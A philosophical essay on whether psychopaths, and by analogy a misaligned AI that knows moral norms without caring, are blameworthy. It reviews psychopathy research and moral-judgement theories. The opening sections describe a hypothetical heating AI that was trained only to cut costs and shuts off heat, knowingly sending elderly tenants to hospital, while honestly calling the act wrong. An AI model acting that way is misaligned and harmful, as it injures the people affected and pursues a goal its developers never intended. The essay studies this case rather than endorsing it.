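# Psychopathy and the Culpability of AI That Knows Moral Norms but Does Not Care

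## An agent that knows moral rules and is not moved by them

An agent is culpable, or blameworthy, for an act when blame for it is fitting or deserved. People who do harm usually escape blame by showing that they did not know what they were doing or could not help it. Psychopaths are a hard case because many can state the moral rules other people live by but seem unmoved by them. Philosophers have argued since at least the 1950s about whether such people deserve blame for the harm they do. The question now also arises for misaligned AI systems, which pursue goals different from those their developers or users intended. Such a system might represent human moral norms accurately but give them no weight when it acts.

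### The heating agent and the landlord

A hypothetical AI, the heating agent, controls the heating in a block of flats. Its developers wanted low bills and warm tenants, but training gave it only the goal of lowering costs. During a cold week, it turns off the heat in some flats even though it predicts that this will put two elderly tenants in hospital. The agent never lies. When a tenant asked it beforehand about doing such a thing, it answered that the act would be seriously wrong and predicted exactly how people would judge it.

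In the building next door, a landlord with psychopathy does the same by hand because he wants the saving. He expects two of his elderly tenants to end up in hospital, and he would say, if asked, that closing the valves is wrong.

Neither the landlord nor the heating agent is mistaken about the facts or acting under threat, so neither can be excused on those grounds. One might suspect that the landlord's moral talk is a performance, since lying is among the marks of psychopathy. The heating agent's honesty removes that suspicion in its case, but does not show what its moral statements amount to.

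Nobody disputes that both caused the harm. Baxter, in *Moral Responsibility and the Psychopath*, distinguishes causal from moral responsibility with the example of a computer virus that destroys the only copy of his manuscript. The virus is causally responsible for the loss, but saying so is not a moral judgement of it, and what its makers deserve is a separate question. The heating agent differs from the virus in at least one way. It forecast the injury and could describe what was wrong with causing it, while the virus carries no information about what the loss means to anybody. The dispute is over whether this difference bears on culpability, or whether the agent is only causally responsible, as the virus is. Either answer leaves open what the developers deserve.

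### Psychopathy in the clinic and in philosophy

In 1751 David Hume described a "sensible knave" who follows the rules of honesty when doing so benefits him and breaks them without reluctance when it does not. Ramirez, in *Psychopathy, Moral Reasons, and Responsibility*, reads the knave as an early portrait of a psychopath. According to *Biomedical moral enhancement for psychopaths*, the first clinical description was reportedly the French psychiatrist Philippe Pinel's account of "insanity without delirium" early in the nineteenth century. The modern concept comes from *The Mask of Sanity* (1941), in which the American psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley identified sixteen traits in patients who kept returning to hospital or prison for cheque fraud, bigamy, theft and assault. Most were not murderers. They claimed to understand right and wrong, but Cleckley thought they were pretending. He compared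 one of them, Frank, to a colour-blind man and added that "there is no way for him to realize that he does not understand".

The Canadian psychologist Robert Hare turned this portrait into a test, the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised. An assessor interviews the person, reads their prison or hospital file, and scores each of 20 items 0, 1 or 2, for a total between 0 and 40. *Cortical Structure in Relation to Empathy and Psychopathy in 800 Incarcerated Men* (Radecki, Maurer and colleagues, 2026) describes two factors that cover most of the items. Eight items concern the person's emotions and dealings with others, and include superficial charm, grandiosity, pathological lying, manipulation, and a lack of remorse or empathy. Ten concern the person's way of life, and include impulsiveness, irresponsibility and poor control of behaviour. The usual cut-off is 30. *Associations of brain structure with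 psychopathy* explains that some researchers outside North America use 25 because European offenders score lower on average than North American ones. At the cut-off of 30, about 1.2% of adults and up to a quarter of prisoners are psychopaths.

The *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual*, the American psychiatric handbook, does not list psychopathy as a separate disorder. The closest condition it lists is antisocial personality disorder, which clinicians can diagnose from a history of fights, frauds and arrests. According to figures Ramirez cites, about 80% of prisoners meet the criteria for antisocial personality disorder, but only 15% to 38% score as psychopaths.

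Most philosophers argue about a simpler, idealised psychopath, a generally rational agent who cannot see other people's pain as a reason not to hurt them. Baxter opens his book with such a figure, who sees other people as either obstacles or useful. An ordinarily selfish man might change if someone confronted him with his selfishness, but Baxter's figure has nothing to appeal to. Explaining to this figure why a tenant's health should matter would be like explaining red to someone who sees only shades of grey.

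Hare's checklist does not pick out this kind of agent. Someone with full marks on all eight interpersonal and emotional items and zero on the ten lifestyle items scores 16, plus at most 4 for the two items that belong to neither factor. The maximum of 20 is ten points below the cut-off, and Radecki and colleagues put men with 20 points or fewer in their low-psychopathy group. A prudent, orderly and completely callous landlord would therefore not qualify, so the landlord in the example must have been impulsive or broken rules in the past to have been diagnosed. Ramirez makes a related point, taking "successful psychopaths", who have the personality traits and stay out of prison, as evidence that crime is not a necessary part of the condition.

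It is also unclear whether people who do pass the cut-off have the incapacity that philosophers ascribe to them. Green, in *why we may be looking at psychopathy all wrong*, describes a review of 66 studies, covering 5,711 people, in which 89% of the tests failed to show that people with psychopathic traits had less empathy than others. This is weak evidence that the groups have equal empathy, because small samples can miss modest differences. Radecki and colleagues studied a large sample of 804 imprisoned men and found that the 178 who scored 30 or more reported less sympathy for unfortunate people than the 289 low scorers. They also reported taking other people's point of view less often, but that gap disappeared once the researchers allowed for the difference in sympathy. This is roughly what one would expect from someone who sees what the cold does to a tenant and minds it less. But a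 lower average on a questionnaire falls far short of showing total blindness to others. Larsen, in *The Neuroscience of Psychopathy Has a Spin Problem*, goes further and says that reviews of the research, including the experiments on moral judgement, give no basis for describing psychopaths as severely incapacitated morally.

In 1959 Barbara Wootton objected to the diagnosis itself, arguing that psychopathy could never excuse wrongdoing because doctors diagnosed it from wrongdoing. Baxter replies that Hare's checklist has made the diagnosis independent of anyone's criminal record. That seems overstated, since one of the checklist's factors covers antisocial living, and Sebalo, Sebalo Vňuková and Anders (2026), in *Validation of the Psychopathic Processing and Personality Assessment in the Czech Republic*, list circularity among the standing criticisms of the checklist. Wootton's objection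 does not apply to the idealised psychopath, because one can describe his incapacity without mentioning anything he has done. But a verdict on him applies to a real landlord only as far as the landlord resembles him.

### Blame, excuses and exemptions

Some philosophers have treated blame purely as a way to influence behaviour. Moritz Schlick held in 1930 that asking who is responsible means asking whom one should punish or reward for punishment and reward to be effective. On that view, holding the heating agent responsible would amount to little more than penalising it in further training whenever flats went cold. R. Jay Wallace objected that such accounts leave out the attitudes involved in blame, which are responses to what a particular agent did; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* reviews the exchange. The dispute over psychopaths mostly concerns this backward-looking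 blame, which Brink (2013), in *Responsibility, Incompetence, and Psychopathy*, describes as a fitting response to wrongdoing for which the agent is culpable.

The usual account of such blame goes back to P. F. Strawson's essay "Freedom and Resentment" (1962). It describes the reactive attitudes, such as resentment, indignation and gratitude, which are responses to the good or ill will that people show one another. When the daughter of a tenant in hospital resents the landlord for closing the valves, she is reacting to the quality of the landlord's will, meaning the regard or disregard for her mother that his act expresses. If the boiler had failed instead, the flat would have been just as cold and her mother just as ill, but she would have had nobody to resent. Strawson includes indifference among the offending attitudes, alongside contempt and malevolence. This matters here because the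 landlord and the heating agent want to save money and need not wish the tenants any harm.

A reactive attitude can be fitting or unfitting, much as fear is fitting when its object really is dangerous. Philosophers disagree about what thoughts resentment includes, and so about what must be true of the landlord for the daughter's resentment to fit. Peter Graham holds that resentment is the thought that someone violated a moral requirement of respect. Jada Strabbing holds that it also includes the thought that the person could have acted with a better will, and Gideon Rosen adds the thought that the person deserves to suffer for what he did. The landlord's inability to care about tenants may be no defence if resentment includes only the thought that he was disrespectful, but if it also includes the thought that he could have shown them more regard, his inability makes that further thought false.

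Blame can be inappropriate for two kinds of reason, which philosophers call excuses and exemptions, following Gary Watson. An excuse shows that a particular act did not express the ill will it seemed to express. The landlord would have an excuse if he had closed the valves because he smelled gas. An exemption means that the agent is not subject to moral demands at all, at least for a time. The landlord would be exempt if he had closed the valves during a psychosis, believing that the radiators were poisoning everyone. Strawson thought we take an "objective attitude" towards exempt people and see them as people to be "managed or handled or cured or trained". He counted among them those who wholly lack a moral sense. Nobody proposes an ordinary excuse for the landlord in our example, who knew what he was doing and had no good reason for it. If anything protects him from blame, it is an exemption,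 though perhaps one that covers only part of his life, since he can reason about rent and contracts as well as anyone.

### What a culpable agent must know and be able to do

Most theories of when blame is appropriate share two requirements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Responsibility* presents them as a knowledge condition and a control condition.

The epistemic condition says that a culpable agent knows, or could be expected to know, what it is doing and that it is wrong. A heating agent whose sensors wrongly showed the flats to be empty would not meet this condition. The words "could be expected to" cover careless ignorance. The encyclopedia's doctor, for example, gives a patient the wrong blood because she skipped the chart to get to a round of golf, and her ignorance is her own fault. Both agents in our example knew the relevant facts, since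 they foresaw that someone would end up in hospital. The heating agent certainly also knows which acts people count as wrong, but it is contested whether that amounts to knowing that an act is wrong. Levy (2014), in *Psychopaths and blame*, observes that the recent debate over psychopaths has centred on whether, or in what sense, they understand what morality requires.

Control covers issues from coercion to addiction, but the part that bears on psychopaths is the capacity condition, which requires that a culpable agent be able to recognise moral reasons and act on them. Responsibility theorists also call this ability moral competence, as Talbert (2021) does in *Psychopaths and Symmetry* when he asks whether blame depends on it. A greedy landlord who could see a tenant's illness as a reason but prefers to think about something else meets the condition and is plainly culpable. The idealised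 psychopath does not meet it. To an observer the two look the same, because they close the same valves for the same sum of money and each may say that he knows it is wrong.

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza gave the most influential account of this capacity in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They divide responsiveness to reasons into receptivity, which is recognising that something is a reason, and reactivity, which is acting on that recognition. A landlord is receptive if he can see a tenant's pneumonia as a reason to leave the valve open, and reactive if that reason can move him to do so. On their account, a responsible agent may miss some good reasons, but those it recognises must form an intelligible pattern. If it accepts one reason as sufficient, it should accept a stronger one as sufficient too. The pattern must also include some moral reasons.

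The last requirement, responsiveness to reasons, is the difficult one. A person under hypnosis would do the same thing whatever reasons there were, so he fails any test of responsiveness. The heating agent, by contrast, would leave the heat on if frozen pipes threatened to cost more than the gas saved by turning it off, and it would change its plan again if the price of gas fell. Similarly, the landlord might keep his tenants warm to avoid a large enough fine. Both respond finely and flexibly to a wide range of reasons, but not to moral ones. Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Are Psychopaths Responsible?*, attributes this gap in psychopaths to a lack of receptivity, the ability to recognize reasons. He grants that psychopaths are often impulsive, but says that philosophers and lawyers have worried about whether they grasp moral reasons in the first place.

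Much of the disagreement about psychopaths would be verbal if "responsible" had several senses and the parties were using different ones. Watson distinguished two senses, and David Shoemaker later added a third. An act is attributable to an agent when it reflects the agent's character or commitments. Turning off the heat is attributable to the heating agent if it results from a goal the system steadily pursues rather than from a stuck relay. An agent is answerable for an act when one can ask it to justify its judgement about reasons. The landlord is answerable if a tenant can sensibly ask him why he considered the gas bill more important than her lungs. An agent is accountable when it is a fitting target of resentment, indignation or sanction. The landlord is accountable if the daughter's resentment is fitting and the tenants may rightly shun him for what he did.

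Accountability seems to require more than attributability, because sanctions hurt, and it may be unfair to hurt someone for ignoring a demand he could not grasp. Judging that an act shows someone to be callous is not unfair in this way. Philosophers known as attributionists reject this contrast. They hold that a person is accountable for any act that reflects the right kind of attitude, however he came to have that attitude.

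### The puzzle and the main answers

A landlord who closed the same valves and then lay awake over it would have done the same harm, but most people would judge him less harshly because he felt ashamed. The psychopathic landlord sleeps well. His calm makes him look like a paradigm of evil, worse than the ordinary greedy man who has to push a troubling thought aside. But he is calm because he is unable to see what there is to be troubled about, and Baxter asks readers to imagine that his genes, a childhood of trauma and neglect, or some mixture of the two made him that way. Inability through no fault of one's own is about as good an excuse as there is. His inability to be troubled could therefore be used both to condemn him and to excuse him.

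Neither intuition nor criminal law gives a clear answer about whether psychopaths are responsible for what they do. Wallace listed them among the "accepted exemptions" from responsibility and went on to explain why they belonged there. Baxter thinks this was too quick, because he has trouble finding any settled intuition of his own and reports that people he has talked to have the same trouble. Courts have traditionally refused to accept psychopathy as grounds for an insanity defence, and they may treat a lack of remorse as a sign of bad character and lengthen the sentence. Yet the M'Naghten rule, the classic English test of insanity, protects a defendant who, because of a "disease of the mind", did not know that he was doing wrong, and Baxter believes one could make a strong case that psychopaths satisfy it. Sinnott-Armstrong would have courts find them not guilty by reason of insanity and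 then confine them securely for treatment, which would protect other people without claiming that psychopaths deserve to suffer.

Philosophers have given three main answers to the puzzle. Baxter argues that psychopaths are not culpable for ignoring other people's interests, because they cannot recognise those interests as reasons. Attributionists such as Talbert argue that psychopaths are culpable, because treating other people as if they did not count expresses all the ill will that blame requires. Sinnott-Armstrong follows Shoemaker in distinguishing kinds of responsibility, and holds that psychopaths are responsible in the sense of attributability but not accountability.

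## What psychopaths can tell about right and wrong

Baxter and Sinnott-Armstrong would both spare psychopaths blame because they think psychopaths fail to recognise something. Psychologists, who have been asking psychopaths moral questions for decades, can partly settle whether this is true. Many psychopaths can recite the rules, so a useful test has to measure more than whether they know them. Psychologists use the best-known test to find out whether a person sees any difference between a rule against hurting people and a rule about what to wear.

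### The moral/conventional task

The psychologist Elliot Turiel and his collaborators developed this test for children. The interviewer picks an act that schools forbid and asks whether it would be all right if there were no rule against it. Sackris, in *Dissolving the Moral-Conventional Distinction*, gives the examples of hitting another child and wearing pyjamas to school. Most children answer that hitting would still be wrong but that wearing pyjamas would be more acceptable. One five-year-old boy told Turiel that hitting would be wrong even in a school that allowed it, because of the harm to the other child, but that children could go naked on warm days if the rules let them. According to Levy, children as young as three reliably tell the two kinds of rule apart.

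In the moral/conventional task, a transgression counts as moral if it is wrong whatever the people in charge say, if it is especially serious, and if people explain its wrongness by pointing to a victim's welfare. It counts as conventional if a teacher or some other authority could make it acceptable. For example, an interviewer could ask a landlord how bad it is to turn off elderly tenants' heating in a cold week, compared with putting the bins out on the wrong day. She would then ask why turning off the heating is wrong, and whether it would still be wrong if the law allowed it. Most people would say that it is far worse, that somebody could fall ill, and that changing the law would not make it acceptable.

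### Blair's patients

In 1995 the psychologist James Blair published the experiment that made the task famous among philosophers. He gave Turiel's material to a small group of offenders diagnosed with psychopathy and compared their answers with those of controls. *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies* notes that they were psychiatric hospital patients in the legal category of "Psychopathic Disorder".

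Blair's psychopaths did not separate moral transgressions, such as hitting someone, from conventional ones, such as wearing pyjamas to a restaurant, in the way the controls did. They tended to say that both kinds would be unacceptable, whoever permitted them. This was unexpected, because someone who saw morality as just another set of house rules should say that hitting is fine once the teacher permits it.

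Blair thought the psychopaths made a show of respecting every rule because they were locked up and hoped that a good impression would help to get them out. On his account, they lacked empathy. Other people's suffering did not move them, so they could not see it as a reason that holds whatever the authorities say. Blair concluded that the psychopath "has not constructed the moral domain". According to Levy, such a person would think causing pain is wrong in exactly the way that parking on a double yellow line is wrong, because there is a rule against it.

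Other philosophers, including Ishtiyaque Haji, Manuel Vargas and Shaun Nichols, have pointed out that the answers could be taken at face value. Perhaps these patients regard all rules as moral rules. That seems at odds with how freely psychopaths break rules of every sort, though people do break rules they regard as moral. On Blair's reading, the answers were a performance, which makes them poor evidence of what the patients thought. They could still be evidence that the patients lacked a moral distinction if a patient who knew where ordinary people draw the line would have drawn it there to seem ordinary. But this assumes that he expected ordinary answers to impress his doctors more than strict ones, and he may well have expected the opposite.

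Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010), in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, raise two further doubts. Blair's adults judged stories written for children, so it is unknown how they would have judged stories written for adults. Juveniles with psychopathic tendencies, whom Blair tested later, made the opposite error, calling most of the acts permissible. A shared lack of empathy does not explain why the two groups erred in opposite directions, but a wish to impress might, if the juveniles had less to gain from seeming reformed.

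The 1995 paper has nonetheless been cited 1,670 times since 2010, by Sackris's count. Sackris finds philosophers using the moral incapacity of psychopaths to argue both for and against the view that moral judgement is a product of reason. That is a lot of argument to base on a small sample and a result that needed explaining away.

### Taking away the reason to impress

Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, changed the task so that prisoners could not make themselves look law-abiding by condemning everything. They gave 109 prisoners, with varying degrees of psychopathy, a list of transgressions, told them that half would be wrong even if there were no rule against them, and asked them to say which half.

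Without that incentive, a prisoner's total psychopathy score did not predict how well he sorted the list. Prisoners with high scores on the emotional part of Hare's checklist did worse, however, and more intelligent prisoners did better. Levy reports that intelligence explained 54% of the variation in the prisoners' answers. He suggests that a clever person can pick up the pattern in how others use moral words, and that a lack of feeling affects his answers only when this strategy stops working.

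The null result for the total score is less decisive than it looks, because a sample of 109 will detect a correlation of about 0.27 four times out of five but will usually miss one half that size. The instructions also made the task easier by telling prisoners that exactly half the acts belonged in each pile. They needed only to rank the acts from worst to mildest and split the list in the middle, whereas Blair's patients had to decide for themselves where to divide them. Levy separately objects that the new instructions tested what prisoners know about other people's moral views.

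The results of a study by Mairead Dolan and Rachael Fullam (2010), which used the youth version of Hare's checklist, fell between these two. According to Levy, participants with high scores could tell moral from conventional transgressions, but not reliably by considering whether an act would still be wrong if an authority allowed it. They had learned which acts count as moral transgressions without firmly grasping what is supposed to make them so. This supports Blair on one criterion but goes against his broader conclusion.

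### Whether the task isolates morality

All of these experiments assume that the three criteria pick out morality, which there are good reasons to doubt. Shoemaker (2011), in *Psychopathy, Responsibility, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, calls the distinction "fractured" and argues that theorists have relied on it too heavily in deciding whether psychopaths are responsible. The criteria do not reliably occur together. For example, Levy notes that pinching someone is wrong because it hurts, but is plausibly less serious than parking across the entrance to a motorway at rush hour.

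Independence from authority is no more reliable as a test on its own. Boxers waive their right not to be punched, so permission can matter even when a rule protects someone from harm. As Shoemaker points out, the claim that permission does not matter must exclude the victim's permission. If the landlord's tenants were away for the winter and asked him to turn off the heat, he would do nothing wrong by closing the valves. Some people with strong moral convictions also think that right and wrong depend on God's authority. They might fail the task for theological reasons, though nobody would call them morally blind.

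Sackris surveys work in psychology and cognitive science that has led many researchers to doubt that moral judgement is a distinct kind of mental process. If they are right, people have no separate moral faculty, so psychopaths cannot be missing one.

These criticisms weaken Blair's conclusion about a missing "moral domain" more than they weaken the questions he asked. The landlord's culpability may well depend on whether he thinks a tenant's pneumonia would still count as a reason if the law changed, and a version of the authority question, followed by "why?", is a sensible way to find out. His culpability does not depend on whether he classifies rules as philosophers do. Shoemaker himself thinks one aspect of the distinction may still matter for psychopaths' responsibility.

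### Dilemmas

Other studies use dilemmas in which preventing a greater harm requires harming somebody. In the most familiar, a runaway trolley will kill five people. In one version, you can save them by flipping a switch that sends the trolley towards one person. In another, you can save them by pushing a large man off a footbridge into its path. Most people approve of flipping the switch but object to pushing the man. Since the number of deaths is the same, many psychologists attribute the difference to an emotional aversion to attacking someone with one's own hands. Psychopaths might be expected to lack this aversion.

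Cima and colleagues gave 21 such dilemmas to 14 psychopaths and 23 other offenders at a Dutch forensic psychiatric centre, and to 35 healthy men. All the groups were more willing to cause harm at a distance than by physical contact, and their answers did not differ significantly. The researchers concluded that psychopaths know what is right and wrong but do not care.

That conclusion goes beyond what the experiment tested. The question after each story was "Would you X?", which is about what a person would do. If psychopaths know right from wrong and do not care, they should differ from other people on this question but give normal answers about what is permissible. Either the psychopaths answered as if they had been asked what is permissible, or the sample was too small to show a difference. The second explanation is plausible because the psychopaths said yes more often than the comparison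 groups on eight of the eleven contact dilemmas in which the harm would benefit others. On four of them the gap was 20 to 40 percentage points, which is three to six men in a group of fourteen.

The researchers also tried to check whether the psychopaths were lying by asking how important it is to keep a promise to a friend or not to steal. The groups gave similar answers. This check seems weak, because a liar could very easily guess the approved answers to such questions.

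Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013) ran a better test of the slogan in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*. They asked 102 students whether it was acceptable to sacrifice someone for the greater good and whether they would do it. Students with more psychopathic traits were more likely to say that they would, but no more likely to say that it was acceptable. We would expect this of people who know and do not care. But these were students describing themselves in a questionnaire, and the landlord's case is much more extreme.

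Part of the trouble may lie in treating psychopathy as one thing. *Rational, emotional, or both?*, a study of offenders, found that the four facets of Hare's checklist had contrasting associations with choices in moral dilemmas. Such associations can cancel out, leaving the total score unrelated to those choices. The dilemmas may also be the wrong test. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that they test abstract principles, whereas most theorists think the deficit concerns other people's distress. A psychopath might be able to compare one death with five and still see little wrong with terrifying someone.

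### The pooled results

Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, combined 27 samples totaling 4,376 people. Some participants had answered moral dilemmas, and others had taken tests based on the work of the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, who thought that people advance from self-interested moral reasoning through respect for convention to universal principles. In one such test, people read about a man who could steal a drug to save his dying wife, then rank the considerations that bear on what he should do. People who rank the risk of prison first get a low score.

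The overall correlation between psychopathy and unusual answers was 0.14 (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.22), which means psychopathy accounted for about 2% of the variation in people's answers. The correlation was 0.16 for dilemmas and 0.10 for moral reasoning, though the second was not statistically significant. It averaged 0.03 in the seven unpublished samples and 0.18 in the published ones, so the overall figure may be too high. Marshall and colleagues interpret these results as evidence against a pronounced general deficit in moral understanding.

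A utilitarian might object that even 0.16 should not be treated as a measure of misunderstanding, because the analysis scored a willingness to kill one person to save several as the atypical answer.

 

Utilitarian philosophers defend that answer on moral grounds, so someone who gives it has not necessarily misunderstood anything. The samples also differ from the people in dispute, since most were students or members of the public, and only two of the dilemma samples, with 80 people between them, used Hare's revised checklist. The analysis also did not include the moral/conventional task, so it cannot settle the argument over Blair's patients.

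### What people weigh, and what they would sell

Glenn, Iyer and colleagues (2009), in *Are All Types of Morality Compromised in Psychopathy?*, studied how much different moral concerns matter to people, whereas tests of dilemmas and reasoning are used to find mistakes. They recruited 2,517 volunteers through a website and measured their psychopathic traits with a questionnaire. Most of the volunteers also rated how relevant concerns about harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity were to their moral judgements. For example, they rated how relevant it was whether someone was harmed.

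In one study, volunteers with more psychopathic traits gave less weight to harm and fairness. For each standard deviation increase in psychopathy, concern about harm was about a fifth of a standard deviation lower, while concern for authority was no lower. Marshall and colleagues pooled this study with others and again found the strongest negative correlation for harm (-0.26), but they also found a small one for authority (-0.14).

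Glenn and colleagues then asked 1,252 of the volunteers how much money they would want for breaking a norm in secret and without consequences, such as burning their country's flag in private. Answers could range from nothing to a million dollars, or people could say they would never do it. Those with more psychopathic traits named lower prices in all five areas, including authority, even though they had given authority as much weight as anyone when judging right and wrong. They seem to have accepted that norm as others did but been more willing to break it for money. However, the payments were hypothetical, and people who don't mind breaking norms may also be more willing to admit that they would.

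For harm, however, the volunteers reported caring less even when making moral judgements. They may still have known as much as other people. The landlord could know that others treat a tenant's illness as decisive and truthfully report that he gives it less weight.

### Reactions too fast to fake

All the evidence so far relies on what people choose to say, which is a weakness because lying is one of the signs of psychopathy. Sinnott-Armstrong therefore looks for reactions that people cannot control. He proposes that someone who really appreciates that murder is wrong will react negatively to the word "murder" before having time to think.

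*Implicit moral evaluations* (Cameron, Payne and colleagues, 2016) describes a task in which two words flash up in quick succession, and the participant must ignore the first and say whether the second names something morally wrong. If "murder" comes just before "baking", some people will mistakenly call baking wrong. A tight deadline, of 400 to 800 milliseconds in the first experiment, makes such mistakes common enough to study.

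A slip can have several causes, and the researchers separate them with a simple model. Let *I* be the probability that the participant judges the second word correctly, as intended. If that fails, *U* is the probability that the reaction to the first word decides the answer. If that fails too, *B* is the probability of answering "wrong" out of habit. The chance of condemning "baking" after "murder" is then

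$$(1-I)\,U + (1-I)(1-U)\,B$$

For example, if *I* were 0.8, *B* 0.5 and *U* 0.3, a participant would condemn baking 13% of the time, compared with 10% if *U* were zero. The model estimates *U*, the quantity of interest, from the pattern of errors across many pairs of words.

Among 235 participants in four experiments, *U* for moral wrongs had a correlation of -0.20 with self-reported psychopathy. For words that were unpleasant but not immoral, the correlation was -0.08, too small to distinguish from zero. The correlation for moral wrongs remained after the researchers controlled for reactions to the unpleasant words, which suggests that it doesn't just reflect weaker feelings in general. But a correlation of -0.20 accounts for only 4% of the variation. It is consistent with a somewhat weaker reaction in people with more psychopathic traits, but is far from showing that psychopaths have no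 reaction.

Sinnott-Armstrong reports a more dramatic result from prisoners. Those with low psychopathy scores reacted to moral wrongs in the usual way, but those with high scores reacted much more weakly or not at all, although they reacted normally to other unpleasant words. He infers that psychopaths use moral language in inverted commas, stating rules that they do not appreciate. He does not give the number of prisoners or the size of the difference, so his summary is weak evidence by itself.

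The task seems to measure what a person is disposed to condemn, whether or not the condemnation is justified. In a fifth experiment, Cameron and colleagues tested people who had voted on a constitutional amendment against gay marriage. Supporters of the amendment tended to condemn innocent words after seeing a reference to gay marriage, and opponents did not, though the difference between the groups was only marginally significant. This makes the task a better guide to a person's own moral attitudes than to their understanding of what is wrong.

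### Knowing and caring

Some critics think there is little left to explain. Cooperman (2026), in *Time to Turn Psychopathy Over to AI?*, quotes Larsen's view that experiments have refuted or failed to support "virtually every single claim about psychopathy". He maintains that people with the diagnosis do as well as anyone else in experiments on empathy, and that their bodies show normal emotional reactions. The many null results in the review that Green describes support this view, but Radecki and colleagues found lower sympathy among high-scoring prisoners. Cima and colleagues also put their participants through a stressful task and found that levels of the stress hormone cortisol rose in the other offenders and the healthy men, but not significantly in the psychopaths. The study included so few psychopaths that this result is only suggestive. Overall, the evidence better fits modest average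 differences in feeling than total emotional blindness or no difference.

Cooperman infers from Larsen's position that if psychopathy does not exist, the people we call evil know exactly what their victims feel and still do not care. This does not follow. Normal scores on empathy tests would be at least as good a reason to think that these people care about others in the normal way, and that something else, such as addiction or a violent upbringing, explains what they did.

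The experiments support fairly firmly the conclusion that psychopaths as a group can identify which acts other people regard as seriously wrong, about as well as other offenders of similar intelligence can. A small shortfall remains possible. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a study in which American online workers judged dilemmas either by their own standards or by what they thought society would accept. The results suggested that people with more psychopathic traits differ somewhat both in their own judgments and in their sense of what society accepts. But no such shortfall would help the landlord, whose case is nothing like a trolley problem. Anyone who can sort Aharoni's list can work out that other people think it is wrong to put two old people in hospital to save on gas.

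Caring is harder to test, because someone who has only learned the right answers can give the same ones as someone who cares. Suppose a better experiment offered prisoners real money to leave a stranger in the cold. If those with high psychopathy scores took it more often, that would be good evidence that they cared less, but not that they were unable to care. An ordinary greedy landlord would also take the money, and he could have done otherwise. To distinguish the psychopath from the landlord, an experimenter would have to find out whether the psychopath can be moved by a stranger's distress when he pays attention to it and tries, and none of these experiments asked him to try.

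## Whether knowing the rules is knowing that an act is wrong

Someone can know that a religion forbids pork without thinking there is anything wrong with eating it. Many psychopaths may regard the rule against hurting people in the same way. If so, their ability to identify acts that other people condemn does not show that they know those acts are wrong. Philosophers who would excuse psychopaths have often relied on this distinction. In a 2015 essay for IEET, a think tank on ethics and technology, John Danaher suggests that the debate has focused on knowledge because the control condition is so deeply contested.

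Applied to the landlord, the argument runs as follows:

1. A person is culpable for a wrongful act only if he knows, or could be expected to know, that it is morally wrong.
2. The landlord does not know that putting his tenants in hospital is morally wrong, and nobody could expect him to know it.
3. So the landlord is not culpable for putting them in hospital.

The argument works only if "know that it is wrong" means the same thing in both premises. If it means knowing which acts people condemn, the second premise is false, since the landlord can say that people condemn what he did. If it means something more, the second premise may be true, but a defender of the argument then has to explain why culpability should require more. Finlay (2011) raises a similar dilemma in *The Selves and the Shoemaker*, arguing that Shoemaker's case for excusing psychopaths from criminal responsibility either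 equivocates or conflicts with the experiments.

### No motive, no judgement

The older argument that the landlord lacks moral knowledge relies on motivational internalism, the thesis that anyone who sincerely judges an act wrong is thereby motivated, at least somewhat, not to do it. A friend might say that eating meat is wrong and then order a steak without hesitation or regret. If she would not choose the vegetarian dish even when it was cheaper and tasted the same, most of us would start to wonder whether she meant what she said. Internalists explain this suspicion by saying that some motivation is part of what it is to make a moral judgement.

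The thesis allows for weakness of will. A landlord who winces but closes the valves anyway had some motivation to leave them open, but his desire for the money outweighed it. The idealised psychopath has no such motivation. According to the internalist argument, he therefore does not sincerely judge that closing the valves is wrong, and he cannot know that it is wrong without judging it to be so.

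Externalists reply that a person can judge an act wrong without caring that it is. Their standard example is the amoralist, who agrees that an act is wrong but doesn't see why that should matter to him. Levy notes that moral philosophers often discussed the amoralist before they began using experimental data. Internalists usually answer that the amoralist uses moral words in inverted commas. By "wrong" he means "what other people call wrong", much as a historian might write that a duellist behaved "honourably" without admiring duels.

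An amoralist can talk this way without lying, as the historian does. The heating agent's honesty therefore does not rule out the inverted-commas reading. The agent could sincerely report that turning off the heat is "wrong" and mean only that people would condemn it.

Psychopaths do not settle whether amoralists exist, because externalists and internalists each need their own theory to describe the case. An externalist who presents the landlord as a living amoralist has to accept his words as a real moral judgement despite his indifference, while an internalist has to treat that indifference as proof that he is not judging at all. In other work, Levy concludes that the question is conceptually and empirically intractable, and that philosophers should settle the psychopath's responsibility in some other way.

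Internalism requires only *some* motivation, which makes the empirical problem worse than it may look. The argument works only for psychopaths who have none, but Radecki and his colleagues found only that prisoners with high scores reported less sympathy on average. A landlord who turns off the heat to save money, but would leave it on if it cost him nothing, simply because the tenants would otherwise be cold, has a little of the right motivation. Internalism requires no more than that, so his behaviour gives an internalist no reason to deny that he judges turning off the heat wrong.

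Victor Kumar tries to avoid the stand-off by treating moral judgement as a natural kind, a real grouping in human psychology that researchers can investigate roughly as chemists investigated water. They can study what clear cases have in common without first deciding whether motivation belongs in the definition. Kumar argues that, by a leading criterion of this sort, psychopaths' capacity for moral judgement is impaired but not absent, so they are not counterexamples to internalism. He still thinks internalism faces a problem, because it cannot explain the moral deficits that psychopaths do have.

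This approach assumes that such a kind exists, which the psychologists and cognitive scientists in Sackris's survey give some reason to doubt. If Kumar is right, though, the second premise is too crude. A person with an impaired capacity for moral judgement may know in part, or know about some acts and not others, and the argument would then support at most a partial excuse. Brink thinks moral responsibility does vary with a person's competence, but he points out that American criminal law mostly treats defendants as either fully responsible or not responsible at all.

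### Predicting a verdict and holding one

Levy's own argument does not depend on internalism. Knowing something requires believing it, so to know that closing the valves is wrong, the landlord must believe that it is wrong. Levy holds that being able to track how others use the word "wrong" is far from enough for such a belief. An atheist who studies a religion's dietary laws may be right about what they forbid more often than believers are, without sharing the belief that eating those foods is wrong. A psychopath may likewise know about morality without holding moral beliefs.

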